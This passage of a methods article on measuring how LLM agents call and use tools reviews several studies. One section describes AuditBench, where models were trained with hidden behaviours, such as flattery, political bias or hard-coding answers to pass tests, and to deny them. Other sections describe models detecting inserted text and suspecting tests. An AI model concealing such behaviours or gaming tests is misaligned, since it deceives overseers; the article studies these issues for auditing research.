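If the agent can make further tool calls that return real results after a wrong one, the test measures whether it recovers, which is easier than resisting the wrong result without those calls. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) show how large the difference can be. They also used HotpotQA and scored answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer.

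| What the searches returned | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| A wrong page first, then normal results | 39.1 | not reported |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Related but wrong pages every time | 9.5 | not reported |
| Paragraphs other than those requested, every time | 4.7 | 2.8 |

A wrong first page lowered Qwen's score by 5.7 points when later searches returned genuine results. Wrong pages throughout lowered it by 35.3 points, to well below its score with no evidence. GPT-4o's score also dropped fairly little after a single wrong result but fell sharply when every result was wrong. In that condition, it used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may have been running out of steps as well as relying on the wrong results.

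The 87.5% recovery rate in the replay study therefore shows that agents can often repair an error when their tools give them the means, but not that they would have rejected the wrong result without that help.

Correct results from later tool calls don't guarantee recovery either. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten recent models the same recorded history of an online-shopping task, up to and including one important value. That value was correct, wrong but plausible, or replaced by an explicit failure. In one example, a tool wrongly describes a fan of local football as interested in "blockchain". The models then continued freely and could get the true value by repeating the original call.

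Across 167 such points, the models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when given the correct value, 51% to 56% when the call openly failed, and 28% to 40% when given the wrong value. They noticed the wrong value and acted on their suspicion in 21% to 34% of runs. When they noticed it, they succeeded in 65.5% of the runs where they repeated the call and 38.7% of those where they didn't. The models chose whether to repeat the call, so the gap may partly reflect easier cases.

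The difference between these rates and the 87.5% on HotpotQA is probably due largely to the tasks. A HotpotQA agent can find the right fact in its next search or remember it. The shopping tasks used private business data, and the experimenters chose questions whose answers depended on the altered value. The shopping agent was also given a history it had not produced, and it usually had no reason to look up a value again unless it suspected an error.

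An experimenter can choose what happens after the changed result according to the question:

| Later tool calls | What a correct answer shows after a wrong result |
|---|---|
| None | The agent resisted the result using its memory or earlier evidence |
| Honest | The agent resisted the result or recovered from it |
| Consistent with the wrong result | The agent resisted a source that stayed wrong |

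Later calls also complicate tests that inject correct results. If an agent receives an oracle result at step 5 but would have found the same fact at step 8, the runs with and without the injection may both end with the right answer, and the result will seem to have had no value. Blocking further calls, as the geochemistry replay did for simulations, tests whether the agent can use the result it has. To measure how much the result matters to the finished task, researchers can allow further calls and compare step counts as well as final answers, since the result may save steps without changing the answer.

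## Agents that obtain good evidence and still fail to use it

A tool that produces good evidence in standalone tests can still fail to help an agent. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, call this the tool-to-agent gap. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained these target models not to admit to the behaviour. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each target. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them captured the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated every target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

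### Success with different tools

The investigator could always chat with the target. Three of the extra tools change how the target produces text. Prefilling supplies the beginning of the target's reply, user sampling makes the target write the user's next message, and text completion gives it raw text to continue without a chat format. The "scaffolded" version of each tool has a helper model write 20 or 100 inputs, runs them all, and returns the results together.

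| Tools | Who writes the inputs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | Investigator | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Investigator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Helper model | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Helper model | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier audits | Nobody | 30.9% |

The summaries come from Petri, an automated auditing program that the researchers had already run on each target. They kept the 50 conversations that Petri's judge scored as most concerning or bizarre, and the investigator could fetch all 50 summaries with one call.

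The scaffolded tools' better results can't be explained by a stronger model writing the inputs, because the helper model is also Haiku 4.5. Some of the gain may come from extra work, since the helper's writing does not count towards the investigator's 25,000 tokens.

The gain also depended on how the targets had learned their behaviour. Half had learned it from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the groups trained on conversations. On the hardest group, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. The tools may have produced little evidence for the investigator to use on this group.

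### Three explanations for the gap

Sheshadri and colleagues give three explanations, only one of which is a failure to call a tool. The investigator never called text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also used some tools badly when it did call them. With prefilling, for example, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway. In their March 2026 summary of the first version of the work, they add that agents often called even a useful tool only 5 to 10 times before returning to ordinary conversation. The 34.5% to 35.0% success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the investigator can use what these tools return.

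The second explanation is distraction. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never raised. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. Investigators found a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Success fell to 22.3% with another tool, honesty steering, which alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest but often made targets confess to faults they did not have.

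Distraction is a failure to use tool results, but it appears as a change in the agent's later tool calls. Someone who counted only calls could easily mistake it for a failure in calling tools.

The third explanation, that the investigator fails to turn evidence into a hypothesis, is the clearest case of poor exploitation. Some targets cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. One tool listed features of these targets' internal activity, including one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The tool takes no arguments, so the investigator could not have called it badly. Yet it asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Another group of targets becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this rising enthusiasm directly, but investigators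 mistook it for flattery.

### What the standalone tests measured

Sheshadri and colleagues developed two ways to test the tools with less compute, described in an appendix. Both run a tool in a fixed way, without an investigator. For text completion, the target continues the single word "Dear" 50 times.

In the single-turn test, Haiku 4.5 receives all of a tool's outputs in one prompt, with a description of the technique, and makes ten guesses. The judge from the agent runs grades these guesses. In the strong-evidence test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the hidden behaviour and judges, one output at a time, whether each would help an investigator who doesn't know it. A tool passes on a target if Sonnet judges at least 10% of its outputs helpful.

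The strong-evidence test is the easier of the two to pass. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than guessing the behaviour, and a tool that returns 50 outputs can pass even if 45 are useless. An output also qualifies if it only points to the right subject and follow-up questions would probably uncover the rest. A tool can therefore pass and still leave most of the work to the investigator.

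The single-turn test is close to a given-result condition, since the same model gets the evidence without asking for it. But the evidence often differs from what the investigator would have seen. The tool that lists internal features took them from one prompt in the standalone test and from 50 in the agent runs. With text completion, the investigator had to write its own opening words. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in the tool outputs. The Petri summaries are an exception, because both tests and the investigator used the same 50.

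A given-result condition would put one fixed set of outputs into the investigator's own context, after an invented call, then let it continue chatting with the target. For text completion, the experimenter could inject the results of a recorded scaffolded call. If success rose from about 35% to nearly 58%, the investigator's main problem would be that it rarely calls the tool or gives it poor inputs. If success hardly changed, the main problem would be using the results. The control could be outputs of the same kind and length from an ordinary Llama model with no hidden behaviour. With the Petri summaries, this control would help show whether the content misled the investigator or having 50 summaries to read was enough to reduce its questioning.

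This condition would not measure the skill of choosing inputs based on earlier findings. One hidden behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. Scaffolded user sampling made the targets write messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the target treated people from different AI companies, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another. An injected result could supply the clue but not the follow-up tests. A fixed result also cannot change in response to hints the investigator may send to the helper model.

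The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* interprets the study as evidence that the bottleneck is the investigator, not the tools. It also warns that Haiku 4.5 is a weak auditor and that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. A stronger investigator might well close some of the gap.

*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a similar gap on other tasks. Ten combinations of model and agent software assessed proposed actions well but were worse at carrying out the work themselves. Many of the failures came from incomplete investigation or from acting too early, which suggests that invocation was a large part of the problem.

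### Evidence in plain view

Agents also leave evidence unused for reasons other than noise. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. In AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps, the help text described a command as returning the full solution to the current task. Agents saw this text in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across a solution file in 79% to 81% of runs and opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in 37% to 50%.

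A model might avoid using a solution it finds because doing so looks like cheating. That probably isn't the only reason, because a change unrelated to cheating also reduced use. In every configuration tested on software repair tasks, agents were less likely to use a solution they had found when they were given a file-editing tool. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a familiar tool start using it right away instead of exploring. More reasoning had the opposite effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort.

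These cases are on the border between the two steps, because the agent has useful text in its context but must make another call to benefit from it. Some of the geochemistry agents in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* likewise computed the right value but never opened the saved report that held it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed without consulting the list. Injecting the solution itself would remove the extra call and test only whether the agent can use the solution.

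### Six models reading the same charts

In the audits, investigators with different tools saw different evidence, but a medical study comes closer to holding the evidence constant. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) changed one fact in a cancer patient's chart and checked whether a model's treatment recommendations changed as they should. An answer scored 1 if they did and 0 if nothing relevant changed. A score of 0.5 typically meant that the model acknowledged the change but kept its recommendations.

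The agent experiment changed the patient's surgical history. For example, if the record of an operation disappears, a treatment planned to follow surgery should become the main treatment. Models had the whole chart from the start in one version, and in the other they used a tool to read any of ten sections, such as procedures or medications. Each model was tested on about 100 pairs of a case and a change.

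| Model | Whole chart supplied | Chart read with the tool | Answers better with the tool | Answers worse with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.070 | 0.273 | 34 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0.065 | 0.235 | 33 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 28 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.170 | 0.230 | 20 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.135 | 0.160 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six models scored higher when they read the chart with the tool, though GPT-5.4-mini's gain is small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.050, although its fully right answers fell from 3% to none and its partly right answers rose from 4% to 10%.

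All six models averaged between 7.0 and 8.3 calls per case and opened the procedures section at similar rates. A model with an invocation problem would have read fewer sections or the wrong ones. If GPT-5.4 had much the same text in its context as Sonnet and still kept its recommendations, the difference probably came from how the models used that text. GPT-5.4 also scored 0.050 when it was given the whole chart and had no calls to make, which further suggests that its problem was exploitation.

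Turk calls the pattern consistent with a lack of responsiveness but not proof of it, and several other explanations remain:

- **Different text.** Similar average rates don't guarantee that the models read the same sections in the same cases. The software also cut each section at 8 kilobytes, which may have removed some of the altered entries. That would affect every model that opened the section, so it could help to explain why even Sonnet reached only 0.273, but not why GPT-5.4 differed.
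- **Justified distrust.** Some edits changed one entry and left others that contradicted it, such as a note describing the patient as "post-op" after the operation had been deleted. Medical professionals reviewed 49 of the surgery cases, and at least one of the three reviewers marked 29 as medically incoherent. A model that rightly refused to act on such a chart scored 0.
- **A stricter judge.** Claude Opus 4.7 graded GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 graded the other five models more leniently. When Opus graded everyone's answers in the main experiment, where models had the whole chart, GPT-5.4 still came last. The judge was the same for both of GPT-5.4's scores in the table, but a strict judge could have hidden a small improvement.

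GPT-5.4 does respond to some other changes in the chart. In the main experiment, it scored 0.582 when the chart gained a treatment that had failed. When mentions of biomarkers (test results that guide the choice of drug) disappeared, it scored 0.394, the second-best result of the six. The cause of its low score here may be specific to surgery or to the way Turk edited those entries.

Turk proposes a follow-up that would feed each model the exact passages it retrieved, without the agent loop, which is a given-result condition. The test would be more informative if it also swapped the passages, so that each model received what the other had read. If Sonnet updated its recommendations with either set and GPT-5.4 with neither, the gap could not be explained by the models having read different passages. Distrust of the supplied passages could still explain it, so the edits would also have to be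 coherent.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that analyse biological data. In a control, edits that left the evidence intact, such as renaming identifiers, changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent. When the experimenters removed the evidence for the right answer, the Claude agents noticed the loss but still earned 77% of the credit by giving the original answer.

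### Acting on a supplied result

One benchmark already scores a model's tool calls separately from its use of tool outputs. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control simulated robots and can call tools for tasks such as recognising objects or planning a route. In one test, the experimenters choose a tool and the model writes a call to it. The model then receives a tool output and has to give the robot's next action. This second stage is a given-result condition, because the model receives the output whatever it wrote in the first stage.

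The table shows the share of correct responses. The first column covers only situations that required a tool, and the first two columns come from separate tests.

| Model | Recognised that it needed a tool | Chose the right tool | Wrote a well-formed call | Gave the right next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
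| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

All eight models in the study wrote well-formed calls 94% to 96% of the time, but their scores for the next action ranged from 0.04 to 0.74. They were clearly worse at using results than at writing calls. This comparison overstates how well they call tools, though, because a well-formed call can still be the wrong call. For several models, choosing the right tool was about as hard as using its output, and Qwen3-32B missed more than half of the situations that needed a tool.

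The score for the next action may also be too harsh, since the model has to match one reference action, so another sensible action might count as wrong. Qwen3-8B's score of 0.04 is especially doubtful. On a set of household tasks, tools raised the same model's success rate from 0.20 to 0.72, which would be hard to achieve if it could use only one result in 25. The test also lacks a no-information control.

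In full tasks, whether agents failed more often to call a tool or to use its output depended on the kind of task. Ignored outputs accounted for 47% and 43% of the errors on two sets of household tasks. On navigation and object handling, agents more often failed to call a tool, which accounted for 36% and 45% of the errors.

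## Working out from the scores where the failure lies

Once a model has answered the same questions under all five conditions, the experimenter uses the scores to work out which step to repair. The invented example below shows the arithmetic.

### An invented example

Suppose that a model answers 200 questions under each condition:

| Condition | Correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 90 | 45% |
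| No-information control | 84 | 42% |
| Given result | 150 | 75% |
| Forced call | 138 | 69% |
| Free choice | 110 | 55% |

The information adds 66 correct answers (150 − 84), but the tool adds only 20 under free choice (110 − 90), so the free-choice gain understates how useful the information is. Of the 46-answer difference, the model loses 40 when it has to get the information itself, 12 because of its queries (150 − 138) and 28 because it doesn't call the tool (138 − 110). The extra message accounts for the other 6 (90 − 84).

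To check this split, the experimenter can separate the questions on which the model called the tool under free choice from those on which it didn't:

| Questions | Free choice | Forced call | Given result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with a call | 42 | 42 | 48 |
| 140 without a call | 68 | 96 | 102 |

On the 60 questions where the model called the tool on its own, forcing a call did not change the score, and giving the result added 6 correct answers. On the other 140, forcing a call added 28 correct answers and giving the result added 6 more. So all 28 answers attributed to missing calls come from questions where the model had not made a call. If forcing had also changed the score on the 60, it would probably have affected something besides the decision to call, such as whether the model reasoned first.

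This model lost more than twice as many answers to missing calls as to bad queries, so the developer should work on missing calls first. But the model also got 50 questions wrong when it had the result, more than the 40 it lost through invocation. It may have used the result badly, or the result may have lacked something it needed. The experimenter could inject the final answer for those 50 questions. If the model then got nearly all of them right, that would mean that it accepts a tool's answer, and that its errors came from misinterpreting the fuller result or from something that result left out.

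### Testing the difference question by question

The given result and free choice differ by 40 answers. To judge whether chance could explain this, the experimenter compares the two answers to each question:

| | Right under free choice | Wrong under free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right with given result | 102 | 48 |
| Wrong with given result | 8 | 42 |

The 144 questions with the same outcome in both conditions say nothing about which condition is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 56 and asks whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Let *b* be the number of questions that the model got right only with the given result, and *c* the number it got right only under free choice. In the form used in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the test computes:

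χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|48 − 8| − 1)² / 56 ≈ 27.2

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 27.2 or higher about twice in 10 million. When *b* and *c* are small, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) does.

A reader who saw only the scores of 75% and 55% would have to treat them as coming from two separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference would be 4.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from about 11 to 29 points. Pairing the answers reduces the standard error to 3.5 points and narrows the interval to about 13 to 27. Without pairing, the experimenter would need about 360 questions per condition for the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula behind this saving:

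SE²(paired) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

The correlation is high when the same questions tend to be hard in both conditions, which is likely when one model answers them all.

The saving matters most for small differences, such as the 12 answers between the given result and the forced call. If the model answered 16 questions correctly only with the given result and 4 only with the forced call, the exact test would give a p-value of about 0.01. If the counts were 36 and 24, it would be about 0.16. The scores are 75% and 69% in both cases, so readers need these counts as well as the percentages to judge how strong the evidence is.

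Some answers differ between conditions by chance. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 disagreed on about 15% of the labels, which would be 30 of 200 questions. Random disagreements favor each condition about equally often, so they make a real difference harder to detect but don't create a false one on average. Averaging each question's scores over several runs reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, two runs per question reduce the variance of a score by a third compared with one run, and four reduce it by half.

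Questions that share a document or an injected result are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was three times the naive one. Five conditions also make ten pairs, so some differences will look significant by chance. The experimenter can choose the three main differences in advance and correct for three tests, or use a statistical model that covers all the conditions together. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes one such model.

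Gurram used a paired test to measure how much one bad query reduces accuracy. After a model had written its first tool call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The answer was wrong only with the altered call in 286 pairs, and only with the original call in 47.

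These figures come from a program that checked each run against what the tools should have returned. A panel of three language models graded the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points. The panel's reference answers described the task without stating the correct answer. The panel marked most answers wrong in both conditions, and pairing can't correct for poor grading.

### What different patterns can mean

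Most patterns of scores have more than one explanation, and one extra condition can often decide between them.

| Pattern | Possible readings | Condition that would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Given result well above control, free choice near no tool | The model seldom calls, or its queries fail | Forced call |
| Given result and forced call similar, free choice much lower | The model misjudges when to call, or the prompt or software suppresses its calls | Free choice with other wordings and the model's built-in call format |
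| Given result well above forced call | The queries return poor results, or making calls disrupts the model | The model's own call and result, copied into the given-result set-up |
| Given result near control, both low | The model can't use the result, or the result is insufficient | The final answer as the injected result |
| Given result near control, both high | The model already knows the answers, or it ignores results | Questions about invented facts |
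| Control well below no tool | Any extra message distracts the model, or this control's wording misleads it | A second control with different wording |
| Forced call above given result | The model's own queries find better evidence, or the invented call confuses it | The same injected result as plain text in the user message |
| Free choice above forced call | The model avoids calls that would mislead it, or forcing turns off its reasoning | Both conditions with reasoning turned off |
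| All scores similar | The information makes no difference, or gains and losses cancel out | Repeated runs, compared question by question |

In Soni's comparison, 18 of the 19 models skipped a needed call more often than they ignored a result. But a low free-choice score doesn't always mean that a model should call more. Llama-3.1-70B skipped the tool on 24.23% of the tasks that needed it and called it on 77.73% of the tasks that didn't. Qwen2.5-72B skipped it on 18.57% and never called it unnecessarily. A prompt that encouraged calls might help Qwen, but Llama's main problem is telling the two kinds of task apart. An experimenter can see this difference only by including tasks that need no tool.

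The software around a model can also produce a pattern that looks like a trait of the model. Gurram's altered arguments had almost no effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because 165 of its 175 altered runs executed no tool. The model usually wrote its call and its final answer in the same reply, and the software accepted the answer without running the call. Under the same software, Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs, compared with 93.5% when it used its built-in format. Before attributing missing calls to the model, the experimenter should check whether the software discarded any.

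### Objections to inferring ability from injected results

When the result is injected, the model doesn't have to recognise that it needs information, choose a tool or write a query. A model that can't do those things will get little benefit from being good at reading results, so the given-result score shouldn't be presented as a measure of tool use. The condition is still useful because the score shows whether better calling would be worth the effort. If the model in the example had scored 112 with the given result instead of 150, training it to call the tool more often would probably have been a waste.

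Injecting a result may also hint to the model that the information matters. A control with the same invented call removes the call's hint, but a relevant record injected alone still suggests that it should be used. The experimenter can reduce this problem by injecting several records, only one of which is needed. Adding some questions for which the injected result is irrelevant would also show whether the model uses results selectively or uses whatever it receives.

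The experimenter's query may be better than any the model would write. In the example, on the 140 questions where the model had made no call, giving it the result added 34 answers, but forcing it to call added only 28. The 28 is the better estimate of what the developer would gain by getting the model to call more often. The remaining difference might come from worse results or from the calling procedure. To find out, the experimenter can copy the model's own calls and their results into the given-result set-up, where the model makes no calls. If the total score falls from 150 to about 138, worse results explain the loss. If it stays near 150, the cause is something else, such as repeated calls or different instructions.

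#### Suspicion of an artificial transcript

A model might notice that it didn't write the invented call and behave differently. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models notice text inserted into their own output. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie games versus blockbusters, and inserted text in which the model seemed to favour the option it normally rejects. When asked whether any of its output had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the method, and never flagged untouched text.

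Models rarely mention a replaced message without being asked. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced an assistant message in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned the change, and they seldom did.

But a model can react to inserted text without mentioning it. In 28% of cases where the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference without identifying the insertion. This may reflect a firm preference more than suspicion, and a model has less reason to resist a looked-up fact.

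The closest evidence on invented tool calls comes from transcripts of coding tasks with many calls. Opus 4.5 was fairly good at telling its own coding transcripts from those of other models but near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some of this ability depended on accidental formatting differences. The testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, which Opus 4.5 cited as a clue, and removing the tags substantially changed the results. An experimenter should therefore check the raw text sent to the model for such tags.

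Two other studies suggest that a model can be affected by text it didn't write even if it doesn't comment on it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" with an odd word such as "scarf" while 19 open models were writing. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned the substitution, but in all 19 models the text that followed became less predictable to the model itself. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that models are more certain of the next word when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's. This effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Neither study used tool calls, and G. and Lindsey note that they don't know what happens when a model's text alternates with tool outputs.

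Models may also suspect that the tool itself is fake. In the simulated tasks of *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most of the models considered, in a majority of runs, whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, visible reasoning suggested that models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single reply and 6% of those in which the model acted step by step. Most of these cases came from one model. This suspicion isn't specific to injection, so if the same substitute tool supplies the results in every condition, much of the suspicion's effect should cancel out when the experimenter subtracts the scores.

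The experimenter can check for the effect of the invented call without further runs by comparing the two scores on only those questions where the model's forced call returned exactly the injected text. Since the information is the same, a consistent difference must come from the invented call or from something else in the set-up.

#### Scores with no room to rise

If two models both answer 198 of 200 questions correctly with the given result, the test can't show which is better at using information. A longer result, or one that leaves more work to the model, may separate them.

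The same problem arises when models start from different levels. Suppose a second invented model scores 140 with the control and 170 with the given result. It gains 30 correct answers, compared with 66 for the first model, but it had only 60 left to gain, compared with 116. The second model therefore made 50% of its possible gain and the first made 57%, so they may be about equally good at using results. It helps to report both the number and the share, because the questions a strong model still gets wrong may also be harder.

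### When internal activity predicts a need for the tool

The model lost 28 answers because it didn't call a tool, but the scores don't show why it didn't. It may have had no sign that it needed help, or it may have had one and not acted on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* offers a way to distinguish these. As the opening section described, a classifier used six models' internal activity before they had written a word to predict which tasks they couldn't do without a tool, and it predicted well.

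The tasks covered calculation, factual knowledge and following a procedure step by step, each at three levels of difficulty. The classifier was trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others. When Llama-3.3-70B had to reason about its tool calls before making them, the calls broke down as Llama-3.1-8B's had, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%. Even so, the classifier could use Llama-3.3-70B's activity to rank a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 94% of the time.

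In the invented example, an experimenter with access to the model's internal activity could train a similar classifier on other questions and apply it to the 140 questions on which the model made no call. If the classifier predicted a need for the tool on most of the questions where a forced call corrected the answer, the developer could try a steering sentence or a different call format. If it predicted no better than chance, the model might need training to recognise the limits of its knowledge.

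The study is mostly about unnecessary calls. By default, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 tasks, so the steering sentence was mainly useful for preventing calls. It reduced Qwen3-4B's calls from 2,118 to 1,309, while accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by almost 10 points and had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about missing calls. The researchers counted a tool as needed if the model failed at least one of ten attempts without it. Llama-3.2-3B needed a calculator on 2,085 of 4,000 arithmetic problems and didn't call it on 1,559 of those. The researchers then traced the decisions of two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In most cases where a model's decision about calling a tool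 didn't match its need, a classifier had correctly identified from the model's internal activity whether the tool was needed.

Letting the classifier force a tool call when it predicted a need, and block one when it didn't, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 37.83% to 14.75%. A mismatch means that the model called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did. This doesn't measure whether its answers were correct, so a forced-call condition is still needed to test whether the extra calls help.

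"Know" may be too strong for what these classifiers detect. A classifier can find a pattern the model never uses, or one that only reflects how hard the question looks. For example, a sum with twelve-digit numbers is visibly harder than one with two-digit numbers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested this by training a second classifier only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At one setting, steering Qwen3-4B with this second classifier gave 82.2% accuracy, close to the 84.8% from the original classifier with a similar number of tool calls. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out surface cues.

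The signal was also weaker on ordinary questions, whose wording gives fewer clues about whether a tool is needed. On six public question-answering benchmarks, the classifier trained on the artificial tasks ranked pairs correctly 67% to 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cheng and colleagues also found that the need for a tool was harder to detect on factual questions than on arithmetic. Asking the model directly whether it needs a tool is not a dependable substitute, because Wu and colleagues found that small changes in prompt format could noticeably change the answer. An experimenter who uses a classifier should compare it with one that sees only surface features, such as the question's length and the size of its numbers.
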